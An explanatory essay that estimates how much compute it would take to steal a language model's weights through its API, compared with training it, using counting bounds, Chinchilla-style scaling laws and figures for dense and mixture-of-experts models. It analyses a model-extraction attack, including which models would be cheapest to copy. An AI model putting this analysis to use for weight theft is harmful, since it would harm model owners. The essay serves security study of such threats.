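# The compute cost of stealing a language model's weights, compared with training and running it

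## What is being stolen and how the cost is counted

Model extraction, or model stealing, means copying a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and studying its outputs, without access to the files that define it. For a large language model, those files hold the weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. Companies often sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send text and get text back, sometimes with a few probabilities attached. The weights stay on the company's servers. An outsider with an ordinary customer account may want to copy the model for less than the cost of training one. The two quantities to estimate are how many outputs the outsider would have to collect and how much computing the whole job would take.

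Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, studied this situation under two assumptions that make it simple enough to calculate. The attacker knows nothing about the weights beforehand, and can learn about them only from the API's answers, not from other clues such as response times. The calculation doesn't cover an attacker who copies the files off a server.

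### Tokens, logits and the forward pass

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The LLaMA models that Carlini and colleagues use as an example have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4 has about 100,000. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Some APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities (logprobs) for the few most likely tokens, and others return only text.

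The server generates that text by sampling. It draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes how to keep this computation manageable. The server saves intermediate results for the earlier tokens, so at each step it runs only the newest token through the network.

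Here, a forward pass means evaluating the model at one token position. Each token of the prompt and the reply requires a forward pass, as does each token of reasoning that the model writes but the service hides. Let f be the number of visible output tokens divided by the total number of positions the model processes. A 900-token prompt with a 100-token reply gives f = 0.1. An attacker benefits from sending short prompts and asking for long replies, which pushes f towards 1.

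### Running a model and training one

The unit of computing is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Let N be the number of parameters. In a dense model, where every parameter is used at every position, a forward pass takes about 2N FLOP per position. The factor of 2 arises because nearly all the parameters are entries in matrices, and the model multiplies each entry by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum.

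Training takes more compute per token than running the model because the training program also has to work out how to change the weights. After the forward pass, the program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and carries the error back through the network, layer by layer. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from How To Scale Your Model, goes through the operations for a single matrix. One multiplication, as large as the forward one, gives the gradient for the matrix's entries, which is how the error would change if each entry changed slightly. Another of the same size gives the gradient for the matrix's inputs, which the program needs to continue into the previous layer. The backward pass therefore takes 4N FLOP per token on top of the 2N for the forward pass, and training on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*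 (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used both estimates, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses the same factors.

For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, a forward pass on one token takes 2 × 10^10 FLOP and the whole training run takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Training on a token takes three times as much compute as running the model on it, whatever the model's size, so the training compute is enough for 600 billion forward passes.

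These estimates are approximate, but good enough for comparisons that span orders of magnitude. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the Chinchilla model, counts each operation for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and its totals are 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND. The simple estimates leave out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens into the current position, and that part grows with the length of the text. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, it outweighs the rest once the context exceeds eight times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside the network), or about 64,000 tokens for a width of about 8,000. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives the corrections for context and vocabulary as fractions of 2N that shrink as N grows, and an attacker who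 keeps the exchanges short can ignore them.

Papers differ on whether N includes the tables that convert tokens into vectors. Kaplan and colleagues leave them out, while the Chinchilla study counts them. A thief wants those tables too, so N has to cover every weight for extraction. Including them makes little difference in a large model. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, the input and output tables together have about 0.3 billion parameters.

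### Bits, and how many models they can tell apart

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten such answers can come out in 1,024 ways, and k answers in 2^k. If an attacker has a fixed procedure for choosing queries and turning the answers into a guess, each possible record of answers leads to one guess, so k bits of answers can lead to at most 2^k different guesses. If there are more candidate models than that, the attacker will get some of them wrong. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't raise this limit, because the choice follows from answers already in the record.

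Bshouty (2017), in *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*, a survey of such problems, states that identifying one function among |C| candidates takes at least log2 |C| yes-or-no answers. An attacker who uses random coin flips needs almost as many. Abasi, Bshouty and Mazzawi (2014), in *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries*, proved that a randomized procedure with a success rate of at least three in four still needs log2 |C| − 1 answers. If the procedure succeeds that often on every candidate, some particular sequence of coin flips must succeed on at least half of the candidates. Once those flips are fixed, the procedure is deterministic and has half as many candidates to tell apart, which lowers the bound by one answer.

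For a language model, the candidates are the possible settings of the weights. A model with N weights stored at 16 bits each, a common format, has 2^(16N) possible settings. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 takes up 26 gigabytes in that format, or 208 billion bits. Let b be the number of bits the attacker must learn per weight. For 16-bit weights, b is 16 if the attacker knows nothing about them beforehand, and less if the attacker already knows something. Let R be the number of bits about the weights that the attacker learns from one visible output token. The attacker then needs at least bN/R visible tokens, a limit called the counting bound.

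R is easy to overestimate. Writing down one token out of 100,000 takes up to 16.6 bits, but when the server draws the token at random, some of those bits reflect only the randomness of the draw. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) gives an extreme example from learning theory, in which a learner proposes a function and receives a counterexample, an input on which the proposal is wrong. In this construction, the counterexamples are so close to uniformly random that each reveals only on the order of 1/p bits about the hidden function, where p is an arbitrarily large prime. The number of queries increases by the same factor p.

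The counting bound also leaves out the work of solving for the weights, and even as a count of queries it can be far too low. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) constructed small networks that return zero except on a tiny patch of inputs, which the attacker can find only by searching. In one case of their theorem, a network with 30 hidden neurons and ten inputs, each with 256 possible values, has about 360 weights. That is fewer than 6,000 bits at 16 bits per weight, yet extracting the network takes on the order of 256^10 queries, or about 10^24. This is a worst case by design, and a trained language model need not resemble it. But it shows that the bound is only a minimum, so a low bound doesn't prove that an extraction would take little work.

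### What counts as a copy

How much the attacker must learn depends on how good the copy has to be. The strictest aim is to recover the exact weights, each in its original position. Jagielski and colleagues point out that for many kinds of network, no amount of querying can achieve this. Their main example is the ReLU network, whose neurons pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves every output of the network unchanged. So does swapping neurons within a layer, along with their weights.

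So the most an attacker can get from outputs alone is a functionally equivalent model, which gives the same output as the original on every possible input. That is enough for a thief who only wants to use the model, and the number of bits to recover is almost the same. For example, the order of the 16,384 neurons in a layer doesn't affect the output and accounts for about 206,000 bits, while the two matrices on either side of that layer hold about 2.1 billion bits in a model of width 4,096. Weight extraction therefore means recovering the weights up to changes that leave the model's behaviour the same, and b stays very close to 16.

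Many attackers would settle for a model about as capable as the original. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish between a copy's fidelity and its accuracy. Fidelity is agreement with the original, including its mistakes, on a chosen kind of input. Accuracy is getting the right answer, whether or not the original did, so a copy that corrects one of the original's errors gains accuracy and loses fidelity. Carlini and colleagues use both terms but define fidelity more strictly, as approximate agreement on all valid inputs, which is close to functional equivalence.

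These aims can differ enormously in difficulty. A program that always returns zero matches the network with the hidden patch on nearly every input, while making a functionally equivalent copy takes those 10^24 queries. Distillation, in which the attacker trains a second model to imitate the first one's outputs, is meant to reproduce the model's capability and does not recover its weights. A copy made by training isn't identical to the original even under very favourable conditions. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the attacker had all the training data and settings, and the best copy reached a fidelity of 93.4%.

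### Who pays for what

"The cost of extraction" can mean the computing the provider does, the money the attacker pays, or the computing the attacker does, and any one of these can change without the others changing.

The provider's machines do the forward passes, at 2N FLOP per position, for prompts and hidden tokens as well as visible ones. The extraction ratio is this total divided by 6ND, the training compute. Comparing FLOP counts somewhat understates the hardware needed for generation, because a FLOP of generation can tie up more hardware than a FLOP of training. How To Scale Your Model explains that in training, each weight a chip fetches from memory serves a very large batch of tokens. Generation produces one token at a time for each request, so the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory unless the server handles many requests together. Google's TPU v5e chip needs a batch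 of about 240 to keep its arithmetic units busy.

The attacker pays the provider's price for each token. Carlini and colleagues define token cost as the number of tokens the attacker sends and receives, which converts directly into money. They count queries separately, as query cost, because most providers limit how many queries a customer can make in a given period, and an attack that makes fewer queries may use more tokens.

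*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) counts a theft aimed at accuracy as a success if it costs less than collecting the data, labelling it and training the model. A commercial service would charge about $2,400 to label CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images. One published attack copies an image classifier with 20 million artificial queries, so it is cheaper than the labelling service only if each answer costs less than $0.00012. An attacker who already has 3,000 suitable images and queries only those breaks even at $0.80 per answer. The paper concludes that the practical threat is often exaggerated, because attackers bear costs comparable to the victim's. It studied classifiers much smaller than today's language models, and the prices will differ, but the same comparison can be made for language models.

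The attacker also needs computing of their own to turn outputs into weights. Bshouty counts queries separately from running time, and one general method in his survey shows why this matters. The method always asks the question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly, and its running time is polynomial in the number of candidates. A 13-billion-parameter model in 16-bit form has 2^(208 billion) candidates, so practical attacks have to exploit the structure of the network instead. Carlini and colleagues list several reasons why earlier attacks of that sort do not scale to production language models, including the models' size, the limited precision of their outputs and their use of tokens as input, which rules out the tiny input adjustments those attacks depend on. If the attacker settles for distillation, training the imitation takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, like any other training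 run.

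## A compute-optimal model

By the counting bound, copying a model through its API takes roughly as much compute as training it did, if its owner trained it compute-optimally. This argument comes from a LessWrong comment on Adam Karvonen's July 2024 post about detecting the theft of model weights. The argument assumes that each forward pass gives the attacker at least some fixed number of bits about the weights, however large the model is. Doubling the number of weights, N, then doubles both the number of passes needed and the compute per pass, so the compute needed to steal the model grows with N². Training compute also grows with N² if the owner doubles the training data whenever the model doubles in size, which is about what compute-optimal training requires.

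This compares only growth rates, so the two costs could still differ by a large constant factor. The comment's claim is also conditional on α = β, where α and β are exponents in a formula for how a model's performance depends on its size and its training data.

### The extraction ratio

The constant factor takes a few lines of algebra. The counting bound is bN/R visible tokens. With short prompts and no hidden reasoning, f is close to 1, so the server does about one forward pass of 2N FLOP for each of them, and the total is

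2N × bN/R = 2bN²/R FLOP.

Writing D as rN, where r is the number of training tokens per parameter, turns the training compute of 6ND into 6rN². The N² cancels, and the extraction ratio is

(2bN²/R) / (6rN²) = b/(3rR).

The ratio depends on the precision of the weights, the amount of training data per weight and the amount the attacker learns per token, but not on the size of the model. If the server also has to process prompts or hidden tokens, the ratio becomes b/(3rRf), which is ten times as high when f = 0.1.

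Extraction and training take the same amount of compute when R = b/(3r). For 16-bit weights and 20 training tokens per parameter, this break-even rate is 0.27 bits per token. The rate is below one bit per token because, at one bit per token, the attacker needs 16 tokens per weight, compared with 20 for training, and running the model on a token takes a third as much compute as training on it.

### Chinchilla and its predecessors

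Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. By the 6ND estimate, training took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. At 16 bits per weight, the model holds 1.1 × 10^12 bits. An attacker who learned one bit from each token would need 1.1 trillion tokens, or 80% of the number used in training. The forward passes would take 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, for an extraction ratio of 0.27.

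Sixteen bits per weight is the right figure here, although *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* describes a second copy of the weights at 32 bits. The training program kept that copy to accumulate small updates and ran the forward and backward passes in a 16-bit format. If the server runs the model in the same format, the extra 16 bits never affect an output, so the attacker can't recover them and doesn't need them to run the model.

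One bit per token is an assumed round number, and a token of text can carry much more. A vocabulary of 131,072 tokens allows up to 17 bits per token. At that rate, the extraction ratio would be 0.016, and 66 billion tokens would be enough to copy a model of Chinchilla's size. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) lists Chinchilla's own vocabulary as 32,168 tokens, which gives a maximum of 15 bits per token and a ratio of 0.018. These figures are for text alone, and an API that also returns probabilities can send more bits per pass.

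The ratio barely changes with model size if the owner follows the compute-optimal recipe. The table starts from the training budgets that *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* projects for models of different sizes, and adds the compute needed for extraction at 16 bits per weight and one bit per token.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Tokens to extract | Extraction FLOP | Ratio |
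|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | 1.21 × 10^20 | 16 billion | 3.2 × 10^19 | 0.26 |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 1.23 × 10^22 | 160 billion | 3.2 × 10^21 | 0.26 |
| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 3.85 × 10^24 | 2.8 trillion | 9.8 × 10^23 | 0.25 |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 1.27 × 10^26 | 16 trillion | 3.2 × 10^25 | 0.25 |
| 10 trillion | 216 trillion | 1.30 × 10^28 | 160 trillion | 3.2 × 10^27 | 0.25 |

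At one bit per token, the big models of 2020 and 2021 took less compute to train than they would take to steal. Gopher, which Chinchilla's developers used as their main comparison, took the same training compute as Chinchilla but has 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens, or about one per parameter. It has four times as many weights as Chinchilla, so the forward passes to extract it would take 16 times as much compute, about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is five times its training compute. Extracting GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, would take 3.1 times its training compute. Compute-optimal training reversed this by using the same compute to train fewer weights on more data.

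### When the two costs grow together

The comment's condition decides whether the ratio stays put as budgets grow. It comes from a formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* for a model's loss, which is the average penalty for the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. The formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not completely predictable. The next term is the loss added by having only N weights, and the last is the loss added by training on only D tokens. Researchers find the five constants by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitting the formula to the results.

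Suppose the owner has a budget of C FLOP. Since C = 6ND, choosing N also settles D, as C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves a loss that depends on N alone, and it is lowest where the derivative is zero:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At this point a 1% increase in the number of weights would reduce the loss by as much as a 1% increase in data, so the owner gains nothing by trading one for the other. Solving for N gives

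N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

Extraction takes 2bN²/R FLOP, which grows as C^(2β/(α+β)) if b and R don't change with model size. When α = β, the exponent is 1 and extraction compute rises in proportion to training compute. If β is larger than α, the best model size grows faster than the best amount of data, so r falls and extraction takes more compute relative to training as C grows. This ratio of extraction to training compute falls if α is larger.

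So the comment's condition is right, but it determines only the trend across budgets. When α = β, the optimal number of tokens per parameter is (B/A)^(1/α) at every budget, and that number could be 2 or 200. The fitted values of A and B make the extraction ratio 0.27 rather than 2.7.

### The fitted exponents

The optimal number of weights grows as the compute budget raised to the power a = β/(α+β), which is the exponent researchers usually report. Extraction compute grows as the budget raised to the power 2a.

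Kaplan and colleagues put a at 0.73. Extraction compute would then grow as C^1.46, and every tenfold increase in the training budget would almost triple the extraction ratio. The Chinchilla experiments contradicted this. Their more than 400 training runs gave three estimates of a: 0.50 from the best points along the training curves, 0.49 from comparing models of different sizes at a fixed budget, and 0.46 from fitting the loss formula. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* attributes much of the disagreement to how the earlier study scheduled the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights), which made short training runs look less effective than they could be. Later work found other causes, which Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) list in *Skaling*: how parameters were counted, the last layer's compute, the warm-up at the start of training, and the tuning of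 the optimizer.

The estimate from the loss formula still looked odd, because its unrounded exponents, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, were far enough apart to break the comment's condition, and the paper gave an extremely narrow range for a, from 0.454 to 0.455. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 240 of the runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They refitted the formula and got α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. They estimated that a range as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs.

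The refit gives a value of 0.513 for a, with a standard error of about 0.02. Extraction compute then grows as C^1.03, with the exponent uncertain by about 0.04, which is consistent with extraction compute being proportional to C. With the refitted constants, the best model for Chinchilla's compute budget has about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion training tokens, very close to the model its developers built.

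Other analyses of the Chinchilla runs agree on the exponent. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds a = 0.51. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of the formula to predict the loss from N and D, and gets exponents close to the earlier ones. Schaeffer's team found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15.2% from those a standard formula gives for the same designs, but the optimum stays near 20 tokens per parameter with either set. That ratio falls by only 0.6 to 1.2 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase in compute.

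Schaeffer and colleagues also changed the counts deliberately. Multiplying them by a constant changes the optimal r but leaves the trend flat. Adding a constant, as happens when one study counts the token-to-vector tables and another leaves them out, changes α and tilts the trend. In experiments on small models, counting or omitting these tables can therefore affect whether extraction is predicted to take relatively less or more compute as models grow.

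Studies with new data give a wider range of exponents. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects published exponents from many fields, and its newer values of a for ordinary transformers trained on web text run from 0.45 to 0.58. Both ends of that range come from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which found 0.450, 0.524 and 0.578 on three datasets. Meta reported a data exponent of 0.537 for Llama 3, which corresponds to a = 0.463.

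The formula itself may also be wrong. It treats the benefits of more weights and more data as independent. In the runs that Videau and colleagues analyse, increasing both together reduces the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. They therefore raise the sum of the two penalties to a power k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

The derivation above still holds with this change, because a positive power of a sum is smallest where the sum is smallest. Only the fitted constants differ. On Farseer, an earlier collection of 404 training runs, α is 0.32 and β is 0.39, so extraction cost grows faster than training cost. On the paper's own 134 runs, α is 0.73 and β is 0.63, so extraction cost grows more slowly than training cost. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also finds that the effects of size and data are not fully separable.

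| Fit | a | Extraction compute grows as | Change in ratio per tenfold budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | C^1.46 | × 2.9 |
| *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, training curves | 0.50 | C^1.00 | none |
| The same, fixed budgets | 0.49 | C^0.98 | × 0.95 |
| The same, loss formula | 0.46 | C^0.92 | × 0.83 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.513 | C^1.03 | × 1.06 |
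| *Neural Scaling Universality* | 0.51 | C^1.02 | × 1.05 |
| Llama 3, from Czech and colleagues | 0.463 | C^0.93 | × 0.84 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.55 | C^1.10 | × 1.3 |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 0.46 | C^0.93 | × 0.84 |

All of these estimates except the 2020 one are fairly close to proportional growth. If a developer increased the budget about 170-fold, from Chinchilla's to 10^26 FLOP, an extraction ratio of 0.27 would change to between 0.16 and 0.6, with the exponent a between 0.45 and 0.58. So α = β is a reasonable approximation for text models, though no fit establishes it as a law.

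### How many tokens per parameter

The level of r is less certain than its trend and matters more. Besiroglu and colleagues find about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but at 10^26 FLOP and above their fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40. At one bit per token and 16 bits per weight, the extraction ratio is 1.3 if r = 4 and 0.13 if r = 40, so the uncertainty in this fit alone could put the largest models on either side of break-even.

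Different analyses of the same training runs can give different optima. *Neural Scaling Universality* puts the optimum for the Chinchilla runs at about 36 tokens per parameter, which gives an extraction ratio of 0.15. For the Farseer runs, the additive and coupled formulas recommend values of r that differ by a factor of about ten at a budget ten times larger than any in the data, and the extraction ratio would differ by the same factor. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that a direct fit and one derived from a formula that includes the batch size (the number of tokens per update) agree on the optimal model size only over a small range of budgets.

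The training data also make a large difference. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) finds an optimum of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two collections of web text, with no significant trend as compute grows. This would give an extraction ratio of about 0.5. For computer code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) predicts an optimum of about 150 tokens per parameter. In the paper's test with a budget of 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP, the model with 150 tokens per parameter reached a significantly lower loss than the one with 20. A compute-optimal code model would have an extraction ratio of 0.036, about a seventh of Chinchilla's.

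Some of the variation comes only from token length. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) finds that changing the tokenizer changes the optimal number of training tokens per parameter but leaves the optimal number of bytes per parameter nearly constant. With longer tokens, r is lower and the attacker has to learn more from each token to break even. Each token also contains more text, so the break-even in bits learned per byte of output is nearly the same for every tokenizer.

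An owner also has little reason to hit the optimum exactly. Czech and colleagues refitted the Llama 3 experiments and concluded that the fixed-budget method overestimates the optimal number of training tokens by about 60% at a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. With the budget fixed, 60% more tokens means a model 1.6 times smaller. Following the biased estimate would waste only 6.5% of the training compute, but it would reduce the compute needed to extract the model by a factor of about 2.6, because extraction compute scales with N². Llama 3 405B, which used that budget, has about 39 tokens per parameter and an extraction ratio of about 0.14. Czech and colleagues also note that developers still often train the largest models in a family near the compute-optimal point, while deliberately training small and medium-sized ones on more data.

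### What the count assumes

The calculation assumes that every bit the attacker learns is new. R is the average number of new bits per token over the whole attack, which can be much lower than the value for the first few tokens. If every 16 tokens disclosed one 16-bit weight, picked at random, the attacker would learn one bit per token at first, but later most tokens would disclose weights the attacker already had. Collecting all N weights would take about N ln N disclosures instead of N. For 70 billion weights, ln N is about 25, so Chinchilla's extraction ratio would rise from 0.27 to almost 7. Stopping at 99% of the weights would lower it to 1.2. Real outputs depend on many weights at once, and well-chosen prompts could avoid some of the repetition, but the counting argument does not guarantee that they would.

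Solving for the weights takes additional compute, which the counting bound leaves out. For Chinchilla at one bit per token, the forward passes take 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP less than training, so the total exceeds the training compute if solving takes more than that. Even if the weights were the unknowns in 70 billion linear equations, solving them by ordinary elimination would take about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, or roughly 400 million times the training compute.

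## Overtrained and mixture-of-experts models

Developers now train many models on far more data than is compute-optimal, which lowers the compute needed to steal a model relative to the compute needed to train it. Each extra training token adds 6N FLOP to the training compute but doesn't change the number of weights, so the attacker still has to learn the same number of bits. Only r changes in the extraction ratio, b/(3rR), so doubling the training data halves the ratio.

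### Why developers overtrain

The compute-optimal recipe gets the lowest loss from a training budget and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added that cost. They fix the loss the developer wants and choose N and D to minimize

6ND + 2N × (tokens the model will process for its users).

A smaller model needs more training data to reach the same loss, but it uses less compute on every token it processes after training. A developer who wants to match a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model, and expects the model to process 10 trillion tokens after training, would use the least total compute by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data. This would take 28% less compute than training and running the larger model.

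This choice also helps a thief, because extraction compute grows with N² and falls by a factor of 4.9. Training compute rises by 29%, so the extraction ratio falls by a factor of 6.3.

Sardana and colleagues also tested whether more data eventually stops helping. They trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the loss was still falling at the highest ratios they tried. Only the smallest model reached 10,000, and the others stopped at 1,000 or below. The gains from extra tokens shrink, and a loss formula fitted only to runs with ordinary amounts of data overestimates them, but the experiments give no reason to expect a ceiling on r.

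### Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-0.6B

Meta trained the Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, so the 8-billion-parameter version has r = 1,875. At 16 bits per weight and one bit per token, an attacker would need 128 billion tokens, and the forward passes would take 2.0 × 10^21 FLOP. Training took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the extraction ratio is 0.0028. Chinchilla took slightly less compute to train, but extracting it would take 77 times as much compute because it has almost nine times as many weights.

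Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, is more extreme. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba trained every model in the family on over 30 trillion tokens in a first stage, about 5 trillion in a second and hundreds of billions in a third. The total is roughly 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter, which gives an extraction ratio of 0.00009. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) lists only 440 million parameters for this model, but that count apparently excludes the token table, which a thief would also need.

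The table below adds four more dense models. Three are from *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The figures for the fourth, EXAONE 4.0, come from *training tokens per parameter*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI. The K2-Horizon token counts cover pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and the parameter counts include the token tables. The ratios assume 16 bits per weight and one bit per token.

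| Dense model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Extraction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 0.00009 |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 1.08 billion | 5.0 trillion | 4,700 | 0.0011 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 0.0028 |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 9.0 billion | 21.9 trillion | 2,400 | 0.0022 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 32 billion | 14 trillion | 440 | 0.012 |
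| K2-Horizon 32B | 34.8 billion | 21.9 trillion | 630 | 0.0085 |

Anyone can download these models, so nobody needs to extract them. They are useful as stand-ins for closed models, whose owners seldom publish parameter or token counts.

With ratios this low, the attack can be inefficient and still take less compute than training. Extracting Llama 3 8B would take as much compute as training it if the attacker learned one bit from every 350 tokens. For Qwen3-0.6B, the equivalent rate is one bit from every 11,000 tokens. If the outputs disclosed randomly chosen weights, many of them repeatedly, the ratio for Llama 3 8B would rise about 23-fold, to 0.065.

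Solving for the weights is still the obstacle. By the linear-equation estimate used for Chinchilla, it would take about 1,100 times the training compute for Qwen3-0.6B and about 470,000 times for Llama 3 8B.

The ratio slightly overstates the savings from extraction, because it compares extraction with the compute the owner used. Someone who only wanted a model as good as Llama 3 8B could train a larger one on less data. With the original Chinchilla constants, which Sardana and colleagues use, a model with 26 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion training tokens would reach the same loss with half the compute. Extraction would take 0.006 of the compute needed to train that model, compared with 0.003 for Llama 3 8B. The refitted constants from Besiroglu and colleagues raise the 0.006 to 0.016. Both figures are rough, since Llama 3 8B lies far outside the range of the training runs used for either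 fit, but they are well below the 0.27 for Chinchilla. The larger model would also take about three to four times as much compute to run.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces some of a dense model's large layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. This lets the model have many weights without needing much compute per token. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. The experts hold 98% of the weights in each MoE layer, based on the layer sizes in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025).

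Let A be the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for one token, and let N still be the total. A forward pass now takes 2A FLOP and training takes 6AD. The thief wants all the experts, so the number of bits to learn is still bN and the number of visible tokens is still bN/R. With short prompts and no hidden reasoning, the extraction ratio is

(2A × bN/R) / (6AD) = bN/(3RD).

Using fewer experts per token reduces the compute for training and extraction by the same factor, so A cancels. This leaves the formula for a dense model with r = D/N, where N counts all the weights.

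Two of the K2-Horizon models come close to a controlled test of this. One is dense, with 34.8 billion parameters, and the other is an MoE model with 37.4 billion, of which about 4.7 billion are active. The developers trained both on the same 21.9 trillion tokens. The MoE model takes about a seventh as much compute to train and would take about a sixth as much to extract. Its extraction ratio is slightly higher, at 0.0091 against 0.0085 for the dense model, because it has slightly more weights.

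Counting tokens per active parameter can therefore make a model look much easier to steal than it is. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is 400 per active parameter, or 20 times Chinchilla's figure. But it is only 22 per total parameter, so the extraction ratio at 16 bits per weight is 0.24, close to Chinchilla's 0.27. The attacker would need 10.7 trillion tokens, and the server would use 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP to produce them.

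| MoE model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter | Extraction ratio at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 22 | 0.24 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 15.5 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,500 | 113 | 0.047 |
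| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 | 21 | 0.26 |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 37.4 billion | 4.7 billion | 21.9 trillion | 4,700 | 585 | 0.0091 |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 379 billion | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 640 | 40 | 0.13 |

*Kimi K2* (2025) gives the figures for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives those for the two newer DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than twice as many weights as V3 and more than twice as much training data, so its ratio is close to V3's.

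The general trend in open models needs the same correction from active to total parameters. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that training tokens per active parameter had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. If tokens per total parameter had grown that fast, the extraction ratio would have fallen by two-thirds every year. The ratio has fallen a lot for dense and small MoE models, but several of the largest MoE models still have about 20 tokens per total parameter. The supply of training data may be one limit on tokens per parameter. Kimi K3, which *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes as having 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 56 trillion training tokens to reach 20 per parameter.

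### Reaching every expert

The MoE calculation assumes that the attacker's queries can reach every expert. An output reveals information about an expert's weights mainly when the router has sent some token in the text to that expert. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each MoE layer has 384 routed experts and uses six of them per token, so an average expert handles one token in 64. This low rate isn't a problem in itself, because the attacker collects trillions of tokens and each one uses experts in every layer.

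Stealing the weights would take more queries if the model used its experts unevenly. If each token reveals something only about the experts that handled it, and the router picks one expert a tenth as often as the average, the attacker would need about ten times as many ordinary queries to cover that expert as for an average one, unless they could find prompts that trigger it. The attacker doesn't need to copy an expert that no input ever triggers, since a copy without it behaves identically.

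Developers try to spread tokens evenly across experts because an idle expert wastes memory. DeepSeek-V4's training adjusted the routing to balance the load and added a small penalty for extreme imbalance within a single text. In the model's first three MoE layers, a fixed function of the token's identity picks the experts, so an attacker can reach every expert in use there by working through the vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Later layers route by context, so an attacker's queries may use the experts unevenly even if use was balanced across the training data.

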